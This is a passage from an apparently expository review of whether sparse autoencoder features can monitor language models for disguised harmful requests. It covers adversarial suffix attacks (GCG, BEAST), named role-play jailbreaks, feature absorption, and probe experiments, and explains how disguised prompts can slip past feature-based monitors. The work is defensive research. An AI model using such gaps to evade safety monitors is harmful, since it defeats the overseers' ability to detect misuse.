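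The paper describes this comparison in two ways. According to its table, the attacker optimised each suffix against the same model it was used on, and so could adapt to the SAE. The caption of its main figure instead describes suffixes optimised against the original model and then transferred to the version with the SAE, which is an easier test for a defence. Readers can use the results for individual models to check which description is correct.

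| Median success rate, calculated from the six models | GCG | BEAST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, suffixes optimised against it | 53.2% | 19.35% |
| Model with SAE, suffixes optimised against it | 20.0% | 9.7% |
| Model with SAE, suffixes transferred from the original | 13.85% | 10.15% |

For BEAST, the suffixes optimised against the model with the SAE give exactly the published 9.7%. For GCG, neither reading gives exactly the published 19.05%, but the suffixes optimised with the SAE give 20.0%, which is much closer than the 13.85% from the other reading. The table's description is therefore right, and the defence held up fairly well even when the attacker could take the SAE into account.

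Part of the drop is not specific to attacks. Harmful requests with no suffix succeeded 30.9% of the time on the original models and 16.0% with the SAE, although in Llama 3.1 8B the SAE raised this rate from 18.8% to 26.1%. Replacing the activation evidently changes how a model answers in general. Some attacks may also fail because the SAE damages the model enough that it writes nonsense instead of a harmful answer.

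How much the SAE discards makes a large difference. In Gemma 2 9B, suffixes optimised against the original model succeeded on it 77.3% of the time. When Saiyed and colleagues transferred such suffixes to versions with SAEs of different sparsity, the success rate rose with L0:

| L0 | Success of transferred suffixes |
| --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

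Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend, but the effect was so small that it is weak evidence. The rate rose from 0.5% with 32 active features to 2.3% with 256, a difference of about four prompts out of 218.

Saiyed and colleagues explain their results by a bottleneck. The SAE lets only a few directions through, so the search for an attack suffix has fewer to use. They also argue that attacks converge on a shared set of features. They measure this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features active on both of two texts divided by the number active on either. The index averaged 0.36 between two attack suffixes, 0.09 between a suffix and a random text, and 0.33 between two random texts. The suffixes therefore activate different features from random text, but they resemble one another only slightly more than random texts do, which is weak support for a special set of attack features.

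### Loss and meaning

The SAE may stop these attacks simply by blurring fine details of the activation that a machine-optimised suffix depends on. Anything else that blurs those details can also break the suffix. Saiyed and colleagues mention an earlier defence that adds random noise to the vectors representing the input tokens, which cut the success of GCG on the Vicuna model from 94% to 0%. Noise has no features, so an SAE's success against attacks is not evidence that its features capture what a prompt means.

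The experiment does reveal a problem for monitoring. If a suffix stops working when the model runs on the reconstruction, it probably relied at least partly on something the reconstruction leaves out. A monitor that reads features without inserting the SAE leaves that part in the model, so the suffix can still work, and the person reading the labels may see nothing that explains why the model complied. They might still see the harmful request itself if the features preserve it. Training a probe on the reconstructions and measuring how far its score drops would test this directly.

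Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data made from known features. Three of them explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features that generated the data. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in the simpler version of the test. When some features were more common than others, every kind of SAE found only the most common ones. This is discouraging for safety because requests for help with serious harm are rare in most training text.

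Even a perfect reconstruction can come from quite different features, as a short proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows. Take an activation av, where v is a direction of length 1 and a is a positive number. Let u be a direction at right angles to v, and give an SAE two features with the decoder directions

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u and d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u.

If both features take the value a / (2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly av. A second SAE can do the same with a third direction, u′, at right angles to both v and u. When θ is 80°, each feature is almost at right angles to the activation it helps to rebuild. Both SAEs have zero error and an L0 of 2, but the cosine between a feature of one and a feature of the other is only cos² 80°, or 0.03. The example is artificial because all the activations lie along one line, but it shows that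 a low error does not guarantee a correct label.

### Training text without harmful requests

One likely cause of loss is that the SAE's training data contained too few examples of what it now has to represent. Kissane and colleagues tested this by rebuilding their Qwen model's refusal direction from a limited number of features, comparing the SAE trained on web text with the one trained on chats. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to do better than the chat SAE did with one.

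The chat SAE's best feature for the purpose was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The closest match in the web-text SAE seemed to represent harm in general, and was often active on words such as "bomb" or "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text mentions harm often but contains few harmful instructions, so an SAE with about 32,000 features is unlikely to learn one specifically for them. A general harm feature would be poor at detecting disguised prompts that avoid such words.

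The SAE's training text mattered more than the version of the model it was trained on. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on web text. These results come from one very small model, with a single SAE per condition, and the harmful instructions were undisguised.

Tests on larger models suggest that the average loss is modest. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained TopK SAEs on web text for six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The unexplained variance rose by about 5% on chats, and by another 2% to 3% when they applied the same SAEs to the chat versions of the models. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, perhaps because their original training already included many conversations.

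But an average can hide a large loss in one direction. Galichin and colleagues took the 64 features in Gemma 2 2B whose activity rose most on harmful instructions and combined them to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. The result had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which leaves about 74% of that direction's squared length unexplained. The features still affected the model's behaviour, since removing this partial direction stopped most refusals. But their 64 labels would give an incomplete account of what separates harmful instructions from harmless ones inside the model.

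Better training data should help. Kissane and colleagues cite earlier work where adding text about biological weapons to an SAE's training data produced more features on that subject, so an SAE for monitoring ought to be trained on jailbreaks as well as ordinary chats. The SAE that Suresh and colleagues used was trained on chats, but its L0 was still higher on successful jailbreaks than on failed ones. Attackers can also invent disguises that don't appear in any training data.

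### New combinations of known concepts

A prompt can be unfamiliar even if every concept in it is common. For example, a jailbreak may put chemical synthesis inside a bedtime story, though the two seldom appear together in ordinary text. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied such combinations with artificial data, where they knew which concepts were present. In the simplest case, the training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. A feature that tracks concept 2 can then look like a good detector of concept 1 until a test pairs concept 1 with concept 3.

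SAEs did poorly on the held-out combinations, and the one-pass encoder was an obvious suspect. It applies the same fixed weights to every activation, and it learned those weights from the combinations seen in training. An older method, sparse coding, solves a new problem for each activation by searching for the z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the FISTA algorithm, which starts from zero and improves the whole list of values step by step. When they gave it the true directions of the concepts, it stayed about 97% accurate on the held-out combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. The activations therefore still contained the necessary information.

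They then ran FISTA with the directions that the SAEs had learned. The results hardly improved, so the encoder wasn't the main problem. The learned directions themselves were wrong. Their typical cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the type of SAE, and more training data didn't close the gap.

If only the encoder is at fault, a monitor could keep its SAE and labels and use more computing time on each prompt, but if the directions are wrong, the monitor needs a new SAE with new labels, and it is not clear how to train one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested a version of FISTA that learns its own directions. It beat a linear probe on held-out combinations of up to 500 concepts, with 92% accuracy against 83%, but like the SAE, it learned poor directions when there were thousands of concepts.

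There is much less evidence from real text. In eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, classifiers averaged 94.6% accuracy on TopK SAE features, 95.6% on raw activations and 95.8% on FISTA codes. The differences are small, and the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts, so the tasks don't measure how well the features work on new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. Without one, their explanation for why an SAE might misrepresent a harmful request inside a bedtime story rests on simulations.

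## Whether a feature tracks intent or wording

Even if the model understands a disguised request and the SAE keeps the harmful part in some feature, anyone reading the features still has to trust that feature's label. Labels come from ordinary text, where harmful requests and harmful vocabulary usually occur together. For example, people who ask how to break into a house tend to mention locks, alarms and burglars. A feature labelled "violence" or "illegal activity" may respond to the request, the words or the general subject, and its most activating texts can look much the same in all three cases. The difference matters a great deal when a disguise removes the words but keeps the request.

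### Four texts about a house

Take a feature labelled "breaking into a building" and four texts that combine intent and wording in every possible way.

| Name | Text | Seeks help to break in | Burglary words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open request | How do I pick the lock on a neighbour's back door and break in without setting off the alarm? | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden request | The Hendersons are away until Sunday. Which of their windows could I get through without the street noticing? | Yes | No |
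| Burglary report | Fix the spelling: a burglar picked the lock on our back door, broke in and set off the alarm. | No | Yes |
| Plant question | The Hendersons are away until Sunday. Which of their plants should I water without soaking the soil? | No | No |

The texts on which the feature is active suggest what it represents.

| Active on | Most likely reading |
| --- | --- |
| Open request and hidden request | The intent to break in |
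| Open request and burglary report | Burglary words |
| Both requests and the burglary report | The subject of burglary, however worded |
| Open request only | Something narrower, such as questions about picking locks |
| All four | Something they share, such as houses |

The label "breaking into a building" would seem reasonable for every row except the last. The usual label scores can't separate these readings either, because they depend on excerpts from a general corpus, where hidden requests rarely appear. The excerpts that activate the feature mostly resemble the open request or the burglary report, while those that don't are about unrelated things, like the plant question.

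A feature with this label can fail in two ways. If it doesn't activate on the hidden request, its sensitivity is low, and a monitor that relies on it will miss disguised prompts. Relabeling the feature won't help the monitor, which needs other features. If the feature activates on the burglary report, its specificity as a detector of intent is low, and the monitor will raise false alarms. The label "burglary" would describe the feature correctly, but the monitor would still lack a feature for intent.

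Four texts are too few to establish whether a feature tracks intent or wording. A feature for question marks would be active on three of them and inactive on the burglary report, for a reason unrelated to houses. A full test needs many such sets, and a probe to confirm that the model recognised the hidden requests.

### Trying to prove a label wrong

The most thorough attempt to separate a concept from its usual wording concerns reasoning instead of harm. When language models work through a problem in writing, they use words such as "wait" and "let" far more than other texts do, so a feature that seems to represent reasoning may only represent those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tried to prove such features wrong. The machine-learning conference ICML published the paper in 2026 as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify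 Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

They set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on text that contains reasoning than on text that doesn't. It must not activate merely because text without reasoning contains phrases typical of reasoning. And it must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

To select candidate features, they took 1,000 texts of written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest value on each text. For each feature they computed Cohen's d, the difference between its averages on the two sets of texts divided by their pooled standard deviation. If a feature averages 5 on reasoning and 3 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, d is 0.8. They kept the 100 features with the highest d. These candidates look good by this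 measure, with an average d between 0.68 and 1.04 depending on the model, layer and dataset, and research on reasoning features often stops around this point.

Ma and colleagues then tested each candidate with token injection. They found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted three of them into ordinary texts, at the front, spread throughout, or in place of other words. They also inserted two- and three-token phrases, and tokens together with their usual context. They then computed d between the altered and unaltered texts and kept the largest effect from any kind of insertion. They classed an effect of 0.8 or more as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium, 0.2 to 0.5 as small, and anything less as negligible.

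The main experiments covered two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, across 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Ma and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. The table pools their counts for each group.

| Effect of inserted tokens | Main experiments | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
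| Large | 43.9% | 31.5% | 4.0% |
| Medium | 11.9% | 17.5% | 9.5% |
| Small | 18.2% | 26.0% | 33.6% |
| Negligible | 26.0% | 25.0% | 52.9% |

The paper reports that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to a few inserted tokens, counting even small effects. The abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but it applies only to the 14 main ones. The range for the other eight is 43% to 96%. Two of those eight changed only how the researchers ranked candidates.

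The small effects are the least convincing. Taking the best of several kinds of insertion inflates the result somewhat. Each effect is also measured against the untouched text, so part of it could come from disrupting the text rather than from the particular words inserted. Inserting unrelated words in the same places would have measured that part. These problems are less likely to account for large effects, which are common in Gemma 3 but rare in Gemma 2. Their rarity in Gemma 2 is mildly encouraging for research on disguised prompts, much of which uses that model.

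For the features that hardly responded to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini received a feature's top tokens and some activating texts, and hypothesized what the feature detects. It then wrote texts without reasoning that fit the hypothesis, and reworded the activating texts while trying to preserve their reasoning. A text without reasoning was a counterexample if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts, and a reworded text was one if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

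In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues ran this search on 248 features, and none met the requirements for a reasoning feature. None of the 117 features they tested from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 met them either. Many features responded to phrases that open a discussion, such as "Let's break down", or to formal phrases such as "We are given". In one example, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine activates a feature because it begins in the conversational style the feature responds to.

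The search behind the result of zero out of 248 looks for counterexamples and doesn't measure how common they are, so a feature that was right on 95% of texts could still fail. Gemini also helped make the final judgement on examples it had written, and the verdict depends on its rewordings still containing the reasoning. The result is of limited use to someone studying ordinary conversations, who mainly needs to know how often a label is wrong. It is more relevant to the risk from an attacker, who, like Gemini in this experiment, only needs to find wording that works.

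### Why a sparse code may favour the words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for words. Suppose an activation has two parts. One is a cue, such as "wait", which always points in the same direction and has strength a. The other is the reasoning itself, with strength b, which varies from text to text and spreads evenly over n directions. Suppose also that the SAE has an ideal set of features, one for the cue and one for each of the n directions, and that its feature values minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of their sizes. Minimising this total shrinks every value by λ/2 and sets any value smaller than λ/2 to zero.

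Let a and b both be 1 and λ be 0.4, so that the threshold is 0.2. The cue keeps a value of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. If the reasoning is spread over 100 directions, its value in each is typically about 1/√100, or 0.1. Around 95 of the 100 values fall below the threshold and are set to zero, and the code keeps only about 1% of the reasoning's squared length. With four directions, it would keep about half. The code therefore loses the reasoning because it is spread over many directions, even though the reasoning is as strong as the cue and the features are perfect.

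For harmful requests, the cue would be a word such as "bomb", and the spread-out part would be the many ways of asking for help with an attack. But the argument only works if intent is spread out. Zhao and colleagues found a single harmfulness direction, averaged over many requests, that changed a model's judgement of harmless ones. If a direction like that carries most of the information about intent, it is more like the cue than the spread-out part, and sparsity would not make the SAE especially likely to drop it.

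### From reasoning to harmful intent

Researchers could apply most of the procedure to harm with little change. They would select features that are more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, insert words such as "hack" or "poison" into harmless texts, and have a language model write harmful requests without the usual words and harmless texts with them. The model's texts would resemble the hard positives and hard negatives of Smith and colleagues, but they would be written to make a particular feature fail.

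Token injection needs more care when testing features for harm than when testing features for reasoning. Adding "wait" to a recipe doesn't turn it into reasoning, but adding "build a bomb" changes what the text is about and might turn it into a request. A feature for weapons should respond to that change. Activity on such a text would count against the label "harmful intent" only if someone had checked that the text was still clearly harmless.

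The features selected can also depend on the dataset. Ma and colleagues selected the top 100 features in the Gemma 3 models with each of two reasoning datasets, one of maths problems and one of general questions, and the two lists shared only 11 to 32 features. If the same is true for harm, features selected on one collection of harmful prompts may not be the ones that matter for another.

These failure rates do not necessarily apply to features for harmful requests. Reasoning can apply to any subject, whereas harmful requests usually have recognisable subjects, and a feature can follow a subject across languages, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. Features for dangerous subjects could therefore survive rewording better than the supposed reasoning features did. But the burglary report has the same subject as the open request, so even a feature that follows the subject perfectly would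 not reveal intent. Ma and colleagues did not test harm or jailbreaks, but they note that features which predict refusal, which is more closely related to harm than reasoning is, also correlate with particular refusal phrases.

### Features that stay silent

Tian and colleagues use a "harmful requests" feature to explain why sensitivity matters. Studying it can show how the model handles harmful input in general if the feature is active on all such requests, but gives a narrower view if it is active on only some of them.

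Label scores are a poor guide to sensitivity, with a correlation of only 0.24 across features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. This is a drawback for safety work, where larger SAEs are attractive because they are more likely to contain a feature for a rare danger. The averages also exclude features that the filters removed, including 79% of those in the million-feature SAEs.

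In early trials, Tian and colleagues also showed the text-writing model the features' labels. This made the new texts less likely to activate the features, apparently because some labels were too general. A feature labelled "illegal activity" may respond to something much narrower, so a user who trusts the label will expect the feature to activate on requests it never covered.

Because the new texts imitate the old ones, a feature for burglary words could score 1.0 on this test and still not activate on the hidden request. A high score is only a minimum requirement for a feature used in a monitor.

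### Feature absorption

Low sensitivity sometimes results from what Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. One of their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B has a feature that is active on most tokens beginning with S. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activation detects the S. Another feature, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

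The "short" feature carried the missing information. Its direction overlaps only slightly with the probe's S direction, about a fifth as much as the main S feature's does, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched off this feature, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the S direction from the feature, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

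Training rewards an SAE for leaving a general feature inactive when a more specific feature can cover for it, because this makes the code sparser. Suppose that phishing emails always count as harmful requests, and that "harmful request" and "phishing" have directions of length 1 at right angles. An SAE could encode a phishing request by activating both features at a value of 1, which adds 2λ to the sparsity penalty. It can instead point the phishing feature along the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, and leave the general feature inactive. The reconstruction is just as exact, but the penalty falls to 1.41λ and L0 falls from two to one. The general feature then activates on every harmful request except those about phishing, and its label doesn't show this exception.

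Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the broader concept did not activate when the narrower one was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Changing the sparsity did not solve the problem. In SAEs with a low L0, letter features tended to be right when active but missed many words. In those with a high L0, they tended to miss fewer words but had more false positives.

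Absorption can happen even when a prompt isn't disguised, but a monitor can partly work around it by also checking the narrower features. In the phishing example, the label "phishing" is warning enough. An SAE trained on many jailbreaks would be more worrying. A feature for a well-known role-play script might be active almost only alongside harmful requests, and could absorb the general direction for harm. Its label would probably describe the script, so a reader would see role-play and miss the harm that the reconstruction also contained. This is a prediction from how absorption works, and Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only on the first letters of words.

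Labelling features from their decoder directions would help with only part of this problem. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAEVerbalizer* that labels inferred from observed behaviour are superficial. They insert a feature's decoder direction into a language model and fine-tune the model's later layers to describe it in words. Such a label might mention the S inside the "short" feature or the harm inside a role-play feature, because the absorbed concept is part of the direction. But it could easily miss the gap in the general feature, because that feature's decoder direction still represents the whole concept. The exception is in the encoder, which determines when the feature is active.

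### An SAE built for safety

General-purpose SAEs may have too few features for harm. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on queries and responses about pornography, politics, violence and terror, and released labels for 1,758 features related to these subjects. Their training data addresses the shortage of relevant text, but the way they selected and labelled features does not separate intent from wording.

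To find relevant features, Weng and colleagues had a language model rewrite each query to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible. A feature passed if more than 75% of the texts that activated it were originals and it was active on more than 20% of the originals. For example, a feature active on 30 of 100 originals and 6 of their rewrites would pass, because 30 of the 36 texts that activated it (83%) were originals. The 20% threshold is deliberately low because a feature usually represents one part of a broad category such as violence, but it allows a feature to pass while missing almost four-fifths of its category.

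The rewrites usually remove both the concept and the words typical of it. One original describes a shooting game in which "terrorist organizations" have taken over a camp, and the rewrite changes them to "enemy forces". Neither text is a request for help with terrorism, so a feature that separates them has detected a word or a subject rather than a harmful intention. Such pairs rarely include anything like the hidden request or the burglary report in the house example.

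A reasoning model then wrote the labels from texts sampled at different levels of activity. The texts came from a set of 200,000, about a quarter of them risky and most of the rest from the Pile. Weng and colleagues scored the labels by simulation, but had a model predict activity for each segment of a text instead of each token. Using eight segments cut the cost by about 55%, and the scores correlated at 0.8 with those from the token-by-token method. The labels predict activity only loosely. DeepSeek-R1, the best of three labelling models compared, reached an average correlation of 0.33 between predicted and true activity.

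Weng and colleagues report no test of these labels on jailbreaks. To check specificity, they asked the model about 20 pornographic websites, 20 invented sites with similar addresses and 20 ordinary sites. Two features seemed to respond to the form of the address. A third, labelled as detecting adult content in several languages, was active on many of the real pornographic sites but almost inactive on the ordinary sites and most of the invented ones, so it seems to reflect what the model has learned about a site. However, all three features were nearly inactive on OnlyFans, although the model confidently classed it as an adult site.

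Weng and colleagues' closest example to a disguised prompt is a single request about child trafficking, written in English and in Hindi. The model refused in English but gave a harmful answer in Hindi. Three middle-layer features that they group under sexual exploitation and human trafficking were weaker in Hindi, falling from 0.62 to 0, 0.47 to 0.18 and 0.42 to 0.34. They conclude that the model did not understand these concepts in Hindi, but they did not probe the activations, so the model may have understood more than the SAE captured. At an earlier layer, the features for sexual words were active in both languages, so someone reading the Hindi features would have seen the request's vocabulary but only a faint sign of the exploitation.

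## Detecting harmful intent from a few features

A monitor can use a classifier to combine several features. If a feature for burglary words is inactive on the request about the Hendersons' windows, features for empty houses or for avoiding witnesses may still be active. A k-sparse probe is one such classifier, and the natural comparison is with a linear probe on the whole activation.

### The DeepMind experiment

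Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test so far in March 2025. They wanted a practical task on which SAEs might beat simpler methods, and chose detecting harmful intent in jailbreaks absent from the probe's training data. They expected sparse probes to generalise better than dense ones. They labelled prompts by what the user asked for, not by whether the model refused.

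For training, Smith and colleagues combined harmful requests from the standard HarmBench benchmark with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set drew on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests; a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake; and an internal set of chats. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and made hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, by pairing harmful-looking texts with innocuous tasks. The OOD set used different jailbreaks and tasks.

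| | Used in training | Held out for the OOD set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play scripts ("AIM", "cocky genius" and a character in a coming-of-age show) and a GCG suffix | "Evil confidant", another role-play script, and a published prompt known as Pliny's "Google" prompt |
| Innocuous tasks | Count the words in the text; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |

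The dataset had 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. Smith and colleagues took activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Keeping the highest value anywhere in the prompt generally worked best, but using only the values at the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about harm at that marker.

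The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the OOD prompts. The activations therefore contained the information needed to recognise harm, even when prompts used the two new jailbreaks.

Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse than the linear probe and could not even fit the training data. Using more features helped, but the notes differ on how many are enough. In the detailed results, probes with five or more features largely close the gap to the linear probe, while the summary gives about 20 as the number needed to fit the training set. Either number is small enough for a person to read the labels. Sparse probes that were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts still did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, although Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. Two methods of choosing the features gave similar results.

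The SAEs' training text explains part of the gap. The original Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on web text, some of it formatted as user prompts, but not on conversations with the model. Fine-tuning them on chats closed about half the gap, and in some cases the best single feature then came close to the linear probe on the OOD set. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that an SAE for monitoring mainly needs more harmful prompts in its training data, although noise could have hidden a small benefit.

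### What the reconstruction leaves out

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes can use every active feature, so their results do not depend on choosing a few good features. The table shows how much worse they performed than the probe trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Loss in training | Loss in test | Loss on the OOD set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
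| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these losses are in AUROC, like the other scores, the original SAE lowers the OOD score from 0.999 to about 0.95. The probe then ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 wrongly, compared with at most about one in 1,000 before. The loss is negligible on familiar kinds of prompts, so anyone who tested the SAE only on those would conclude that it preserved information about harmful intent almost perfectly.

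The larger loss on the OOD set has two possible causes. The reconstructions may leave out part of what marks an unfamiliar prompt as harmful, or they may preserve it in a form that the probe did not learn to use on the training prompts. Training a second probe on reconstructions of some OOD prompts and testing it on others would help distinguish between these causes. If it did as well as a probe trained in the same way on the activations, the reconstructions still contain the information.

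The experiment held out only two jailbreaks, and none of the six it used is a cipher, a translation or a paraphrase. The OOD set changed the sources of the prompts as well as the jailbreaks, so its score does not show how much of the drop comes from the jailbreaks.

The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs because Smith and colleagues used SAE features to clean the data before training any probe. In an early version of the data, a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two groups, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences. If they hadn't, the linear probe might have learned those differences too and done worse on the OOD set.

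### Why a few features fall short

Smith and colleagues suggest four explanations and suspect that several of them apply:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not produce a good sparse probe.
- The SAE may have features for the right concepts, but imprecise ones.
- Some of the necessary features may be missing.
- The SAE may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents harm, so that limiting a probe to a few features does nothing to steer it towards harm.

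A single direction can detect harm better than five or even 20 features, perhaps because it is the sum of many feature directions. Suppose the harm direction is an equal mix of 100 feature directions at right angles to one another. The best combination of five has a cosine of √(5/100), or 0.22, with the harm direction, and the best combination of 20 has a cosine of 0.45. For refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues found that 64 features reached a cosine of only 0.51, which suggests that such mixtures occur in practice.

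Kantamneni and colleagues used three other classification tasks to test whether accidental patterns explain why probes do worse on OOD prompts. For each task, they had a language model rank the labels of a probe's eight features by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on OOD prompts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while the third seemed to need all eight features. These gains were much smaller than the drop in AUROC from familiar to OOD prompts, so accidental patterns were not the main problem.

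One of the failures came from an imprecise feature. The task was to recognise whether a text contained the phrase "living room", and a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. Although the label doesn't mention language, the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any of 15 translations, and wasn't active on the French one at all.

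### Does this test SAEs or sparse classification?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who has used SAE features to remove bias from classifiers, objected to treating the result as evidence against SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split every activation perfectly into understandable features, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of reasonable concepts, and if they don't, that is a limitation of interpretability more generally. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use.

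Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind study, replied that this experiment alone had not changed his mind about SAEs. Other attempts to use them had also failed, problems such as absorption and low sensitivity had emerged, and the few successes seemed niche. He defended the choice of task on the grounds that people want to detect harmful intent, and said he would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to the linear probe. He thought a substantial gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent is not a single concept in the model.

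Marks's objection applies to only part of the shortfall. The probes on reconstructions are not sparse, yet they still did worse on the OOD set, so some of the shortfall comes from the SAE. The rest could come from limiting the probe to a few features, so a poor score from a five-feature probe does not show that the features' labels are wrong or that the SAE has lost the information about harm.

However, a person who wants to recognise a disguised request by reading a handful of labels can only use a few features. If that fails, it makes little practical difference to them whether the SAE is at fault or a few concepts are not enough to identify harmful intent.

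A reader commenting on the DeepMind notes suggested that the model's own concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the benchmark's definition. A linear probe trained on the benchmark's labels would then score higher than the SAE feature, even if the feature described the model more accurately. The reader proposed testing whether features predict the model's behavior, such as refusals. That would better test whether features describe the model, but a monitor for misuse needs to use the human definition.

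### Other tasks and partly random SAEs

The DeepMind result fits a broader pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification datasets, with tasks from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods improved results. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score, then measured its test score. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On eight datasets with out-of-distribution test prompts, SAE probes often generalised worse than a plain linear probe.

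A probe can also use a predictive feature whose label is wrong. One feature identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A monitor using this feature would work well, but the label would mislead anyone trying to understand why. In a safety setting, the same mistake could leave a reviewer unable to tell a correct alarm from a false one.

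A good score from a few features is also weaker evidence than it appears. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network kept its random starting values, or stayed close to them, while the rest trained as usual. On five kinds of ordinary task, including recognising professions, sentiment and programming languages, probes on a single feature averaged 69% accuracy with the partly random SAEs and 72% with the fully trained ones. Label scores were also close, at 0.87 and 0.90. In one setting, an SAE with entirely random decoder directions matched the trained SAE's probe accuracy of 70%.

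The number of features may explain much of this. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features, and the model's activations have 2,304 dimensions. A random direction in that many dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, with the direction for any given concept. The best of 73,728 random directions should reach about 0.10, which is weak but may be enough to classify some texts. Selecting the features that best separate two groups of texts will pick out directions that match the concept by chance.

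The partly random SAEs still learned a good deal, so their scores don't show that features are meaningless. None of the tasks involved harmful intent, but the control would be useful for research on jailbreaks. If five features from a partly random SAE detected disguised requests as well as five from a normal one, the normal SAE's score would be weak evidence that training had found concepts related to harm.

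### Pooling features over a whole prompt

Features have done better when a classifier can use many of them from every part of a prompt. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) describes preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts related to biological weapons. The researchers studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the SAEs on extra biology text. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other datasets.

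The best method for features was max-pooling, which takes the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the prompt. A feature active on one incriminating word in the middle then counts as much as one active at the end. Max-pooling gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features as using the last token alone. With max-pooling, features beat raw activations on every synthetic dataset, but raw activations from Claude did slightly better on the remaining dataset, called "human".

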